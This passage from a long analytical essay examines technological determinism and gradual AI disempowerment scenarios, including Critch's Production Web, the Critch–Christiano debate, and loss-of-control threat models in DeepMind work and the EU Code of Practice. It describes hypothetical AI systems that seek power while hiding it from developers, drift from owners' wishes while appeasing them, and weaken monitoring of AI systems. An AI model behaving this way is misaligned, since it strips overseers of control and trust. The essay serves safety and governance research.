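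The historian Leo Marx made the complaint closest to the one about AI stories. He argued that when people write that "technology" changes society, they treat many decisions by firms, engineers and governments as a single thing with its own powers. Readers then stop asking who uses it and for what.

### Dafoe's defence

In a 2015 article, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later worked on AI governance at Google DeepMind, tried to keep what was useful in technological determinism. He noted that scholars mostly use the word "determinism" to dismiss other people's claims. He preferred to apply it to any claim that puts more emphasis than usual on technology's independence from what people want or on its power to shape society. These two ideas are distinct and resemble Heilbroner's two questions, and each comes in stronger and weaker forms.

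| Claim | Strong form | Weak form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technology develops independently | Inventions arrive in a fixed order, whatever people want | Existing knowledge and industry limit what people can build next |
| Technology shapes society | The steam-mill produces capitalism | Factory machinery requires workers to turn up at the same time |

A person can accept one claim and doubt the other. FPRI's *War and Technology* (2009), for example, holds that technology shapes warfare more than any other outside force, but that it only "opens doors" and doesn't determine what happens. Someone who holds this view can say that governments are free to choose which weapons to develop, and that those weapons will still change warfare.

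Dafoe also argued that determinists and their critics may both be right within certain limits, which he called scope conditions. The most important is the scale at which they look. Pinch and Bijker traced about twenty years of the bicycle's development and found people arguing, choosing and changing their minds, but someone comparing industrial countries in 1900 would find much the same bicycle in all of them. Similarly, a forecaster might correctly predict that most police forces will use AI to sort complaints without knowing what any particular chief will do with it.

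In the last part of his article, Dafoe described a mechanism, military-economic adaptationism, that could make large-scale patterns predictable even though people choose freely. A group that adopts a useful technology becomes richer or stronger. Rivals that decline it lose trade, territory or wars, until they either adopt it or disappear.

Suppose there are 20 countries, and half of them decline a new weapon for good reasons. If in each generation half of the remaining refusers lose a war or adopt the weapon, only one or two will be left after three generations. Anyone who understood the weapon could have predicted that few countries would hold out, though not which ones.

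Japan shows both how the mechanism works and when it doesn't. Japanese armies used guns in large numbers in the civil wars of the sixteenth century. The Tokugawa shoguns then ended the wars and restricted foreign contact, and gun-making hardly advanced for about two hundred years. In 1853 the United States sent steam warships to demand trade. Twenty years later Japan had a new government, a railway and a conscript army. Its rulers could have refused to modernise in 1800 or in 1860, but refusing was far more dangerous in 1860.

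White's argument about the stirrup can be defended in this way too. He wrote that a new device only opens a door and doesn't force anyone to go in. But he also thought the Anglo-Saxons suffered badly for not making full use of the stirrup, when Norman cavalry helped to beat them at Hastings in 1066. Hastings was only one battle, though, and the English had just marched south after fighting another.

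Dafoe's mechanism works only if a technology gives a real advantage and nobody can suspend the competition. More than 180 countries manage without nuclear weapons, partly because allies protect some of them and partly because treaties reassure the rest about their neighbours. Most governments have also agreed by treaty to give up biological weapons, which are hard to aim. So countries can refuse a powerful technology and survive if they refuse together or don't lose much by refusing.

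### Jedlička's complaint

In August 2026 Jedlička applied the old criticism to gradual AI scenarios. His two examples are the gradual disempowerment thesis and an account by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and job losses build up until society collapses. He credits both with bringing economics, culture and politics into a subject that engineers had dominated, but he thinks they use the social sciences superficially, so that society mostly just receives whatever AI does to it.

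His main objection is that these accounts include only reinforcing feedback, in which each change encourages more of the same, and leave out feedback that slows a process down. For example, if AI does 10 per cent of a country's work and its share grows by 20 per cent each year, it will do about 62 per cent after ten years. But if people resist more as the share rises, so that each percentage point AI gains takes half a point off its growth rate, growth falls towards zero as the share approaches 50 per cent. The two cases look nearly the same in the first year, so the early trend can't show which one is true.

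Jedlička expects resistance because people act on what they believe is happening. If enough customers think a sound bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, whether AI caused a round of redundancies may matter less than whom the public blames. He imagines people whose jobs depend on AI companies forming an "AI-loyalist" bloc, opposed by people who have lost their work or independence. He thinks today's displaced workers may organise better than earlier ones because many are highly skilled professionals. The Writers Guild of America went on strike in 2023 and won a contract that bars studios from requiring writers to use AI.

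A single worldwide slide also seems unlikely to him because countries will differ. The European Union regulates more strictly than the United States and has stronger protections for workers, while the Chinese Communist Party controls both the companies and the public discussion. In their private lives, some people may become attached to AI companions and defend them, while others may feel that the systems are running their lives and push back.

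From this he develops the idea of a social singularity. A technological singularity would be a point at which AI itself transforms everything. A social singularity happens earlier, when the expectation of such a point becomes strong enough to change what governments and companies do. Like Marx's forecast, a warning about AI could then help prevent what it predicted.

His evidence for revolt is mixed. He cites the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in England in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers smashed threshing machines, and says that their direct effects were often short-lived. The government did crush the Luddites, and Parliament made breaking stocking frames a capital offence. But Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, whose history of the Swing Riots he cites, concluded that threshing machines did not return on their old scale for some time. The Swing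 Riots are therefore a better example of the slowing feedback he has in mind than he allows, though farms did eventually adopt the machines.

At the end of the paper, Jedlička concedes that he hasn't turned his mechanisms into a procedure for writing scenarios, or specified the conditions under which each one would decide the outcome. Societies have often corrected themselves, but he warns that the examples come from societies that survived. He also acknowledges that failed uprisings can strengthen the people in power, and that the future might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any revolt. His blocs are about as vague as the actors he criticises. He doesn't say who would lead the "anti-AI radicals", which country they would appear in first, or how they could stop an AI company.

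### How good are the replies?

Kulveit and colleagues say more about resistance to gradual disempowerment than Jedlička suggests. They ask whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it, and they cite corporate lobbying as one obstacle. They also describe "cultural antibodies", meaning the wariness people slowly developed towards spam, online radicalisation and addictive social media. They think this slowing feedback exists but that AI will change culture too quickly for it to keep up. Near the end they call for help from sociology, anthropology and political science. Jedlička's view is roughly that they should have had that help already.

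So it isn't quite true that they consider only reinforcing feedback. Their passage on protest is weaker, because it assumes a state that has already automated its surveillance and much of its police and military. Such a state could probably suppress unrest, but until then its police officers and soldiers are still people, some with relatives who have lost their jobs. People would also have to enforce the limits on protest that David Duvenaud expects. Whether people lose control might depend on whether mass unemployment comes before or after automated policing, and neither side says which it expects.

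Dafoe's mechanism is a better reply to the point about national differences. If AI gives a large enough advantage, countries that restrict it will fall behind, and the differences will shrink. Kulveit and colleagues argue similarly that people who resist pressure to replace human workers will lose out to those who don't. But the European Union and the United States are allies, so strict rules would put Europe at risk of slower growth, not conquest. It might accept this for decades, much as many European countries accept shorter working hours.

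Competition also leaves many things undecided. Jedlička uses railway gauges to show how much can depend on single events. Parliament settled Britain's gauge in 1846, and the Union's victory in the Civil War helped to standardise American railways, which had more than twenty different gauges. An advocate of Dafoe's mechanism could accept all of this, because competition explains why every industrial country built railways but not which of several workable gauges they used. Human control might turn out to be like the gauge, which would be a problem for the gradual stories. If a country can keep people in charge of its AI with little competitive disadvantage, whether it does so will depend on laws, strikes and accidents rather than on competition.

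The mechanism also removes groups that decline a *useful* technology. A country that adopted AI and then lost control of it would not obviously win. A rival that used AI nearly as well and kept control might outlast it, just as an army with slightly slower guns beats one whose guns explode. Dafoe's mechanism leads to Christiano's ending only if keeping control hurts a country's competitiveness more than it helps, or if the harm from losing control comes too late to affect the competition. Tom Davidson and the defenders of gradual disempowerment had reached the same disagreement, about whether keeping control is a lasting competitive disadvantage, without using the older literature.

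### What the older debate settled

Hardly anyone now defends the strong form of determinism. The histories of the bicycle and the stirrup make it difficult to claim that a machine brings about a particular society by itself, and a writer who says that AI will do so has to explain how. Most historians would also accept that technology isn't neutral. Thomas Hughes, who studied electrical networks, offered a compromise called technological momentum. He argued that people shape a young system fairly easily, but as it grows it acquires engineers, investors and customers who need it to continue, and it starts to shape people in turn.

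The debate didn't settle how much choice competition leaves. Heilbroner ended his article by suggesting that determinism was a problem of a particular period when technical change had sped up but the institutions for guiding it were still primitive. If he was right, societies could grow out of it by building better institutions. On Dafoe's account, they would also need to stop competing or agree on what not to compete over, which is much harder. Later examples are mixed, since governments have controlled lead in petrol fairly well but carbon dioxide rather badly.

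The critics also had political reasons. Dotson (2015) notes that scholars widely recognise an antidemocratic slant in determinism, and he finds it in the Silicon Valley ideal of "permissionless innovation", the freedom to build things without asking first. People who think a technology is unavoidable have little reason to vote on it. A gradual AI story with no people in it could have the same effect, because it leaves readers with nobody to petition or sue. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* raises the question of which warnings lead to constructive action. One of its examples is an October 2025 video in which US senator Bernie Sanders warned that AI could wipe out the working class. If such a warning moves people to act, they will supply some of the resistance that Jedlička found missing.

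None of the older cases, such as the bicycle and the stirrup, involved a technology that could itself work against the people trying to control it. Historians can say a good deal about how companies, armies and voters behave around a new machine, but much less about a machine that is trying to influence them.

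## Can a harmful process be explained without naming who decides?

Ellul's critics treated the missing decision-makers as a gap in his argument. Some writers on AI risk leave them out deliberately, because they think who decides makes little difference to the outcome.

### The slope and the avalanche

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued for a view of this kind in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, about a month before Christiano published his post. People mostly sorted the dangers of AI into misuse, where someone uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system does something its makers didn't intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm. They wanted analysts to also look at structure, meaning the incentives and the situation that a technology creates among many actors. Researchers now call dangers that arise this way structural risks.

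The main example is the railway timetables of Europe before the First World War, which interlocked so tightly that a country had to mobilise its whole army quickly or not at all. On one interpretation, which historians still dispute, this pushed governments into war largely because they feared their rivals would be ready first. The railways ran as their designers intended, and nobody misused them.

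One applies the structural view by imagining a change in a single person's behaviour and asking whether the danger would fall. Training engineers better makes sense if a more careful engineer would have prevented the harm, but concentrating on the engineer helps little if somebody else would soon have done much the same thing. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what triggered the slide.

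They also describe a case involving AI, in which one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Commentators blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that over-sensitive braking would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

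This is a structural explanation, and it still specifies who acted, what they decided and why. A structural explanation can name the decision-makers as long as replacing them would have changed little. That is uncertain in Uber's case, since one stubborn safety engineer might have kept the brake on.

The word "structural" can also hide responsibility. In a discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah noted that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests to him that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Incentives also play some part in nearly every disaster, so it is hard to say which disasters count as structural. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* points out that if the category means risks where structural causes are especially important, its boundaries will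 be vague.

### The Production Web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, made the idea more exact in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), which describes processes that tend to reach the same result whoever carries out the steps. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one of them stops to look in a shop window, the rest keep going and he hurries to catch up. It is also agent-agnostic, since different people can lead at different times. Critch adds that persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere is sometimes easier than persuading one person to drop out.

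His main story, the Production Web, begins with several technology companies selling software that analyzes a firm's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can direct staff without them. The software spreads through nearly every industry, and firms that keep human managers start to fall behind.

The most automated firms, in materials, property, construction and utilities, begin trading with one another. New manufacturers appear that can build almost anything with robots, and soon the whole network can run without outside firms. One company produces a version of the software that can do engineering work, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced the workers at most of these firms, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

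The firms find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so regulators lose the paper trail. Even worried board members can't tell whether their own companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Legal cases are hard to bring because competition law is based on harm to consumers, who are getting plenty of cheap goods. By the time people agree that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and everybody depends on them. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people can't live.

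Critch then varies the story. In one version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, the banks automate themselves and regulators demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries have to follow or decline. Every version ends the same way. Critch concludes that competitive pressure to produce works as a control loop that keeps the process on course, as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature. Someone who finds the loop can predict the direction of change or try to alter it without knowing which jobs go first.

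Critch wrote all the versions himself, though, and a writer can change a story's early steps while keeping its ending, so their shared ending isn't evidence that a real economy would end up there too. One admirer of the post also thought Critch assumed that a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available, although big companies can be inefficient for a long time and customers may object to automation.

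A fast version of the story has much more detail. An imaginary company called CoinMart invents a currency and releases free software for automated bargaining, which people use to set up organisations that run themselves. Five of them exist by day 30, and by day 150 they have deals with almost every major company. One builds free houses, at first 10,000 a day, and others run news sites that make the public feel it has won the lottery. By the second year, factories are building more factories across the Earth. The dates and quantities make this version easier to picture, but they don't help to explain why the organisations still end up with goals that their founders wouldn't have chosen.

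### Alignment or coordination?

Vanessa Kosoy and Paul Christiano both replied that the AI systems in the Production Web weren't doing what their owners wanted. Critch asked which decision showed this. Christiano answered that it was hard to point to one, because the story includes few concrete decisions by any system.

He asked how companies whose systems all aim to benefit shareholders could end up maximising production instead. He accepted that competition makes firms produce and reinvest a great deal. But a firm that reinvests still has owners, and he thought competition doesn't determine how it eventually uses the proceeds. If food and oxygen were running out, a company aligned with its owners should work as hard to get those as to build its next factory.

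Critch answered with a scene, not in the original story, that shows who decides, what they decide and why they don't reverse it. A company's automated chief executive meets regularly with the board, which corrects it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to carry on without them, even after it warns that it will follow their wishes less closely. Every company's board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach a deal, and Critch suggests that antitrust law is one obstacle.

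Christiano called a system that keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting away from what they really want "a paradigm example of being misaligned". Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree, and warned against treating near-perfect alignment as perfect. If each decision preserves 99.99 per cent of what the owners want, and the losses compound, almost nothing is left after a million decisions.

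They also disagreed about the size of the competitive pressure. Christiano thought that looking after people costs so little that firms willing to ignore them would gain ground very slowly. He estimated that if others save 99 per cent of their income and he saves 95, his share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew ten-thousandfold. If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the loss would be about 31 per cent. Critch agreed that the long-run cost is tiny, but he expected organisations devoted to gaining power to pull ahead early, before anybody had agreed to restrain them.

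Carl Shulman doubted that governments would let this happen. He argued, as Tom Davidson later did, that leaders with honest AI advisers would see the danger coming and were few enough to make a deal. When Shulman wrote, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan accounted for over $40 trillion of a world economy of about $130 trillion, and China for over $14 trillion. Critch still put the chance of extinction this century from such a race between two or more cultures at 10 per cent or more. He gave a takeover by a single system at most about 3 per cent. Another reader asked why the automated chief executives wouldn't propose a deal themselves, since each could see the problem.

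Shah thought that the two failures together made the story plausible, and that fixing either one would make it implausible. This seems right. Honest systems would warn the boards in time for most of them to act, and boards that could make binding deals would have no reason to cancel their meetings.

The exchange also exposed a weakness in the idea of a process that nobody runs. Critch suggested that the parts of rival societies most devoted to production would cooperate with each other and overwhelm everyone else. Christiano asked why an American widget manufacturer would share its methods freely with a Chinese one, if it would then lose to competitors that sold theirs. Critch was relying on competition to produce firms that serve production as a whole, but competition rewards firms that look after themselves.

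### Cohen and Elster

Marxists and their critics had been arguing for years about functional explanations, which account for why something exists or persists by its effects. In *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), the philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that Marx's central claims are functional explanations. On his reading, a society has a particular system of ownership because that system helps the society's tools and skills develop.

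Explaining something by its effects can seem backwards, since effects come after their causes. Cohen answered that a thing's tendency to have the effect explains it, and this tendency exists beforehand. Suppose shoe factories grow wherever bigger factories would make cheaper shoes, and stay small everywhere else. Cohen thought this would be good evidence that they grow *because* size makes shoes cheaper, even if nobody yet knew how. The owners might have planned it, or the small factories might have gone bankrupt. Similarly, people had good reason before Darwin to think that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly.

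The social theorist Jon Elster thought this let the Marxists off too easily. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) he set out what a functional explanation of human behaviour has to show. Suppose the bakers in a city bake a second batch of bread at noon because their parents did. The noon batch explains itself by its effects only if all of these are true:

1. The behaviour produces the effect. Fresh bread at noon brings in lunchtime customers.
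2. The effect benefits some group, in this case the bakeries that bake at noon.
3. The people responsible for the behaviour don't intend the effect. They are following a family habit.
4. The people who benefit don't recognise the effect, or don't realise what causes it. The bakers think customers come for the location.
5. The effect keeps the behaviour going through a feedback loop that passes through the group. Bakeries with a noon batch earn enough to open branches, which copy the habit, and the others close.

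If the bakers did intend the effect, their intention would be the explanation, so the third and fourth conditions separate functional explanations from ordinary ones. The fifth condition matters most, and Elster thought social scientists usually skipped it. AcaWiki's *Functional Explanation*, which summarises a chapter of his, attributes the mistake to a principle derived from Robert K. Merton, that whenever a social pattern has beneficial, unintended and unrecognised consequences, they explain the pattern. Merton's well-known example was the Hopi rain ceremonies, which don't bring rain but do bring a scattered community together. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain why the Hopi hold the ceremonies unless, for example, villages that gave them up tended to break apart.

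Elster found the same gap in Marx, who noted that a ruling class becomes more secure by recruiting the ablest people from below. It doesn't follow that this is why the recruiting happens. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Elster generally demands an account of exactly how individuals' choices in economic and political life bring the result about. Elster also complained that Marxists could rescue any claim by changing the time scale. They could say that a government that helped business was serving capitalism, and that one that taxed business was serving capitalism's long-term interests.

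According to *“Marxism, Functionalism and Game Theory” by Jon Elster* (2012), a blog post on Elster's 1982 essay, he wanted Marxists to explain society through individuals and to use game theory instead of functional explanation. Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

### Where selection closes the loop

Elster accepted functional explanation in biology because natural selection provides the feedback loop it needs. In 1848 a collector near Manchester recorded a dark form of the peppered moth, which is usually pale. Soot was blackening the trees, so birds could see pale moths more easily and ate more of them, while dark moths survived and had dark offspring. By 1895 about 98 per cent of the peppered moths there were dark. Biologists later watched birds eat the more visible moths, and the pale form returned when the air became cleaner. Researchers can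 check every step of this process, even though no moth or bird planned it.

Markets can work in a similar way. In 1953 Milton Friedman defended the assumption that companies maximise profit by arguing that those that don't will tend to lose money and disappear, whatever their managers think they are doing. Sidney Winter replied in 1964 that this works only if a firm that happens to do the right thing one year keeps doing it and grows as a result, and if conditions stay the same long enough for the others to shrink. A company can follow a bad rule for decades and survive if it owns a valuable patent or the government keeps rescuing it.

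Cohen and Elster agreed that some mechanism must exist, but disagreed about whether one has to know it before making the claim. Elster worried about coincidence. Suppose the towns where big shoe factories would be cheaper also happen to have railways, and the railways attract investors who like big factories for their prestige. The factories would then grow where Cohen's explanation predicts, but for a different reason. Cohen could reply that a researcher can compare towns with and without railways.

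The reply justifies accepting a pattern before understanding it only if the pattern has appeared many times, and no economy has yet gone through anything like the whole Production Web. So even by Cohen's more generous standard, Critch has to supply the mechanism.

### Two accounts of AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a document about national security, mainly proposes that states deter each other from racing for dominance in AI, but one short passage describes an "erosion of control" that closely resembles the Production Web. Most of its steps also appear in the other gradual stories: competition, lost skills, and a dependence on AI that the paper, like Clarke, compares to the power grid. The paper adds that AI speeds up business, so firms need more AI to keep pace, and that armed forces can't give it up because a modern force without it would be outmatched.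 In this account, human managers lose their place "not because anyone consciously aims to surrender authority". The paper calls the result a "structural" loss of control, as opposed to an intentional or accidental one.

| Elster's condition | Production Web | Erosion of control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The behaviour produces the effect | Automated firms negotiate and trade faster | AI saves time and money |
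| A group benefits | Firms that automate, and at first their customers | Companies and armed forces that adopt AI |
| Nobody intends the effect | Managers intend the profit but not the loss of control | The same |
| The group doesn't recognise the effect | Boards notice and worry | Left open |
| The effect sustains the behaviour | Firms that hold back fall behind | The same, and people also lose the skills to go back |

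Neither account meets the third condition for the main step, since managers buy the software to make money. That motive explains why companies automate, and game theory suits the boardroom scene better. Suppose two rival companies each earn $10 million while their boards hold monthly meetings with the automated chief executive. If only one drops the meetings, it earns $14 million and the other earns $5 million. If both drop them, each earns $8 million, because nobody is catching the systems' mistakes. Each company earns more by dropping the meetings, whatever the other does, so both drop them and earn less than if both had kept them.

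The explanation doesn't need to name individual board members because it describes what kind of people make the decision, what they want and what they expect their rivals to do. It also points to a possible way out, since the two companies would keep the meetings if the law required them.

People don't intend the loss of control, so the accounts have to explain it by selection, but selection doesn't necessarily favour it. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrates the problem with a toy that sorts balls by letting the small ones fall through holes. If all the small balls are green, only green balls reach the bottom, although the toy isn't selecting for colour. In Critch's story the market selects for speed, and control is lost as a side effect because human meetings are slow. If someone invented a quick way for boards to check what the software was doing, a firm could be both fast and under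 control, and the market wouldn't select against it.

Critch's loop also changes partway through his story. At first, firms grow by pleasing human customers, but later they mostly sell to each other and, he writes, no longer need to appease people. This leaves unexplained why the firms that won by serving people well would keep winning once good service no longer mattered. The line about serving or appeasing is also a problem, because cheap and useful goods fit a harmless economy and a deadly one equally well. Elster raised the same objection to the Marxist claim about taxes.

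The military part of the erosion passage relies even less on selection. Thousands of companies go bankrupt every year, but conquest has rarely eliminated a country since 1945, so there are few losing states for selection to remove. Governments act out of fear of losing, and particular people have that fear. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who thought the United States would turn to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage by operating at machine speed. Here an official describes the decision and the condition for making it. An agreement that kept the adversaries from going first would remove the reason for that decision.

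Hendrycks and colleagues don't treat the process as unstoppable. Elsewhere in the document, they list keeping meaningful human control over AI-assisted military command among the problems governments have to work on.

### What an account without decision-makers still owes

Biologists can explain the moths without mentioning any particular bird, because any hungry bird would have had the same effect. An account of AI can likewise leave out the decision-makers if the process would have much the same result whoever held their positions. The writer has to give evidence for this, and four kinds of fact are relevant.

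One requirement for selection is that companies differ in how much control their boards keep, and that their habits last long enough to make a difference. If thousands of firms each design their own arrangements, a market could select among them. But if three developers supply nearly all the management software, and each sells every customer the same product, there is little variation to select from. How much control people keep would then depend on what a few dozen people at those developers decided, and a good explanation would have to include them.

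The strength of the pressure matters just as much, and Christiano and Critch disagreed about it most. Neither had measurements, but it could be measured. A company that already lets software set its prices could have managers review the decisions in half its shops and compare the profits. Critch's loop would be weak if the review reduced profits by a tenth of a per cent, but he would have a strong case if it reduced them by 10 per cent.

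How fast the change happens depends on that pressure. Suppose firms with no human oversight start with 5 per cent of a market. If they grow by 10 per cent a year while the others grow by 5, they need about 63 years to reach half the market. If they grow by 30 per cent a year, they need about 14. Parliaments can pass many laws in 63 years, and the technology would change too, so the firms with human oversight might be growing faster by the end. *Superintelligence Strategy* uses "soon" and "over time" where it should give figures like these.

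The remaining fact is how hard the change is to reverse. The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe pointed out that if institutions keep changing until they reach a form that resists change, long-lasting forms will become common even if they do nobody any good. This gives the gradual stories a second way to work, without competition. Suppose that each year 2 per cent of the governments that still run their own welfare departments hand them over to AI, for whatever reason, and none ever takes a department back. After 50 years about 64 per cent will have handed them over, and after 150 years about 95 per cent. If instead 6 per cent of those that have handed over take their departments back each year, the share never rises above 25 per cent. A writer who could show that the rate of taking departments back was close to zero wouldn't need to know which government went first or which minister signed the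 contract.

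## How specific must a threat model be to guide safety work?

Computer security teams plan for attacks that haven't happened yet, by attackers they can't name. They use threat models, which describe what could go wrong and how, in enough detail to choose defences. AI safety researchers have borrowed the term, though many of their threat models are much less detailed.

### Protecting a clinic

Suppose a small medical clinic wants to protect an asset, its patient records. The most likely adversary is a criminal gang that scrambles files and demands money to unscramble them. The gang's route is an email that tricks a receptionist into typing her password on a fake login page. As defences, the clinic can require a code from the receptionist's phone as well as her password, and keep a copy of the records on a disk that isn't connected to the network.

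The clinic needs a different defence against a different adversary. A nurse who left last month might use her old account to look up a neighbour. The login code doesn't stop her, because it goes to her own phone, and the spare disk doesn't help, because she isn't destroying anything. To stop her, the clinic has to close people's accounts on the day they leave.

Knowing the gang's name or the date of the attack wouldn't change the clinic's choice of defences, but knowing the route would. Some defences can be justified with much less detail than others. A manager who heard only that hackers are a growing threat to healthcare couldn't decide between phone codes and closing old accounts, but she could still justify the spare disk, because it protects the records against gangs, fires and careless deletion.

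### How alignment researchers took up the term

Rohin Shah seems to have introduced the term "threat model" to alignment research. His threat models combine a development model, which describes how people come to build very capable AI, with a risk model, which describes how that AI leads to catastrophe. Researchers can then look for problems in current systems that make the catastrophe more likely and try to solve them early. For example, someone who expects very capable AI to grow out of language models and cause harm by deceiving people has a reason to study whether today's language models deceive their testers. Someone who expects such AI to come from simulating the human brain has less reason to.

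A threat model in this sense doesn't need an adversary. The AI systems are the adversary in Part II of the 2019 account, but Part I, on its most popular reading, has no adversary.

Shah was also on the DeepMind team, led by Zachary Kenton, that wrote the *Threat Model Literature Review* in 2022. With it, the team published a threat model that most of them agreed on. They expected developers to reach very capable AI by scaling up existing methods, without many more breakthroughs. Training would reward some wrong behaviour, or teach the system a goal that matched the intended one only during training. The system would then seek power and hide this from its developers, and the people in charge would not understand the danger in time.

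This threat model names no company or particular decision, and it barely explains why people would respond so badly. It was still specific enough to suggest research topics, such as detecting deception and studying how learned goals carry over to new situations.

Shah was later the first author of Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which divides the dangers of very capable AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and concentrates on the first two. It proposes two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers try to build an aligned model, partly by helping people supervise it better, and they also monitor the model and limit its access so that a misaligned one could do less harm.

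The paper offers no such plan for structural risks, which arise from interactions among many actors. This is reasonable for a paper on technical methods, since a laboratory can restrict what its own model does but can't reform a tax system. Still, it means the laboratory recognises the risk closest to gradual disempowerment without planning for it.

### Two threat models in one European document

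The EU's AI Act puts duties on the developers of the most advanced AI models. Developers can meet them by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. Signing is voluntary. The Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The experts who led that chapter assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

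The chapter contains a good example of a specific threat model. Companies must protect unreleased models from theft and specify which attackers they are guarding against, including criminal groups and other outsiders not working for a state. The glossary describes such a group as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with major existing infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company. An engineer can hire ten testers with similar resources, see whether they get in, and fix whatever let them in, without knowing which group will attack.

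The chapter also requires companies to assess the risk of loss of control, which it describes as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists possible sources, including deception, self-replication and power-seeking, but gives nothing comparable to the ten attackers and their budget. Each company has to write its own scenarios, with whatever "number and level of detail" is appropriate. The glossary offers little guidance, since it defines appropriate measures as those suitable and necessary for their purpose, and a risk scenario as one in which the risk might materialise. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the scenarios should illustrate how each risk could arise in real-world conditions.

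It is sensible to let a scenario's level of detail depend on its purpose, provided that somebody checks whether the detail serves that purpose. Companies use the scenarios to estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, and to design tests, since testers must match the skills of whoever misuses the model in the scenario. The scenarios can also determine whether a company needs outside testers, because it can skip them if a new model is "similarly safe" to one it has already assessed.

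To qualify for this exemption, the company must foresee no materially different risk scenario for the new model. If its only existing scenario is that people lose control of the model, any future model would fit it, so nothing would ever count as materially different. A more specific scenario might be that the model, which reviews code for its own developer, approves changes that weaken the monitoring of AI systems. A new model that can also write and install the code would then clearly need a new scenario. A vague scenario therefore makes this condition easier to meet, though the exemption has other conditions, including one about test scores.

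The Code's definition also fits the gradual stories badly, because it concerns people's control over *a model*. The chief executive in the hammer factory story can switch off her robots whenever she is willing to lose money. If every company were in her position, people as a whole could lose most of their influence, and this would not count as loss of control under the definition.

Companies are also supposed to look for other risks to society, and the Code's examples include concentration of power and threats to democratic processes. A company could choose to include gradual disempowerment among these risks, but the Code's requirements for them are less strict. For loss of control, a company has to define measurable levels of risk based on what its models can do. For a risk it has identified itself, it may use other criteria if such levels aren't suitable.

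Critics have also objected that loss of control in general is poorly defined. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) finds that neither the Code nor SB 53, a Californian law on advanced AI, defines the term completely enough to guide consistent oversight, and that most existing frameworks focus on misalignment in individual models. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* argues that policymakers have to act without a shared, usable understanding of the term.

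Some recent documents do cover gradual loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, for example, includes both people passively giving up control and AI systems undermining it, and cites Kulveit and colleagues on gradual change. It recommends trying to understand how disempowerment would work, but describes assessing loss of control as still much more a matter of prediction than of empirical science.

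### Bioweapons beside gradual loss of control

The Code's glossary prefers the term "risk modelling" because "threat modelling" has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, agrees, because a threat implies someone making it and some AI risks may involve no such person. Chin thinks writers mostly describe catastrophic AI risks vaguely, and tries to be more specific by classifying six of them along seven dimensions and tracing a path from cause to harm for each. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are the best specified of the six.

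| Dimension | What it records | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Gradual loss of control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intent | Whether anyone means to do harm | Intentional | Unintentional |
| Competency | Whether the AI does harm by succeeding or by failing | Succeeding | Variable |
| Entity | Whether people or AI systems cause the harm | People | Variable |
| Polarity | One agent or many | One | Many |
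| Linearity | A direct chain of causes, or feedback and cascades | Direct | Feedback and cascades |
| Reach | Whether the harm falls mainly on those involved | Mainly on them | Mainly on them |
| Order | A direct effect or a knock-on effect | Direct | Variable |

Marking a dimension "variable" isn't necessarily a fault. Chin does this where the dimension may not matter much to the risk, and the attacker in a cyberattack may likewise be a person or an AI system. In the terms used here, a "variable" entry is abstract if the risk and the remedy are the same whichever value the dimension takes, and vague otherwise.

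Here the remedies differ. Chin lists safety measures for each value of each dimension. Where people cause the harm, Chin recommends testing what a model would enable them to do. Where AI causes it, the measures include building systems that don't act on their own and making AI agents easier to observe. A reader who looks up gradual loss of control finds "variable" and can't tell which measures to use. Tom Davidson raised the same question about who would end up with the power.

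The paper is also inconsistent about these entries. The section on gradual loss of control marks competency, entity and order as variable, but the summary table at the end marks the risk as competent and first-order, leaving only the entity variable.

Chin also describes each risk as a hazard, an event and a consequence:

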